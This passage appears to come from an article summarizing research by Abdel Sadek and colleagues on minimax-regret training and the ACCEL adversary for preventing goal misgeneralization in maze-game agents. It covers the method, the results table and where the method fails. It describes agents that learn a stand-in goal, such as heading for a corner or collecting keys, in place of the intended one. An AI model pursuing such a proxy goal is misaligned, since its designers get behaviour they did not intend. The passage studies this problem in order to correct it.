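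Their remedy is to change the training objective to minimax regret. The regret of a policy in a level is the best reward anyone could get there minus the reward the policy gets. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret, over every possible mix of levels, is smallest. An agent that ignores the cheese may have a regret close to 1 in a maze where the cheese is far from the corner, however rare such mazes are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. This follows because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero. They also prove the converse, that any policy with this guarantee is within ε of the minimax optimum.

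A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent has high regret and gives them to the agent. The simpler of the two versions tested stores levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and replays those where it is highest. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels to produce similar ones. The agent's weaknesses therefore determine its training data. This resembles corrective feedback, except that the adversary chooses the levels.

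The experiments used three small maze games and varied α from 0.001% to 10%. The baseline was ordinary training, which draws levels at random. The last column gives roughly how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed before the agent learned the real goal.

| Game | Real goal | Stand-in goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese | Top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese | Dish | 1% |
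| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these games. Much longer training made ordinary agents only slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, which is weak support for the idea that an agent's own actions will eventually correct every goal.

The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them taught the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL did best when given the highest possible reward in each level, which a separate program calculated exactly. With this information, it was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

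### Where the remedy fails

An adversary that only replays levels can't use a distinguishing level until it has encountered one. As these levels became rarer, it gave the agents fewer of them, and below some frequency the agents went back to the stand-in goal. The researchers had designed the random changes in the main experiments never to turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so those changes could not help. In a separate test that allowed such conversions, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original levels included no distinguishing ones.

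Estimating regret is a harder problem. Usually nobody knows the best possible reward in a level, so the program substitutes the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent, busy collecting keys, has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0, although it could have earned 3. The adversary then passes over the level that would have taught the agent most. The early goal therefore keeps the program from detecting the agent's mistake, because the program compares the agent only with its own past results.

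The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels it seeks out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designers have one, but note that a reward function may be wrong in such corner cases. An adversary would then train the agent extensively on the wrong reward.
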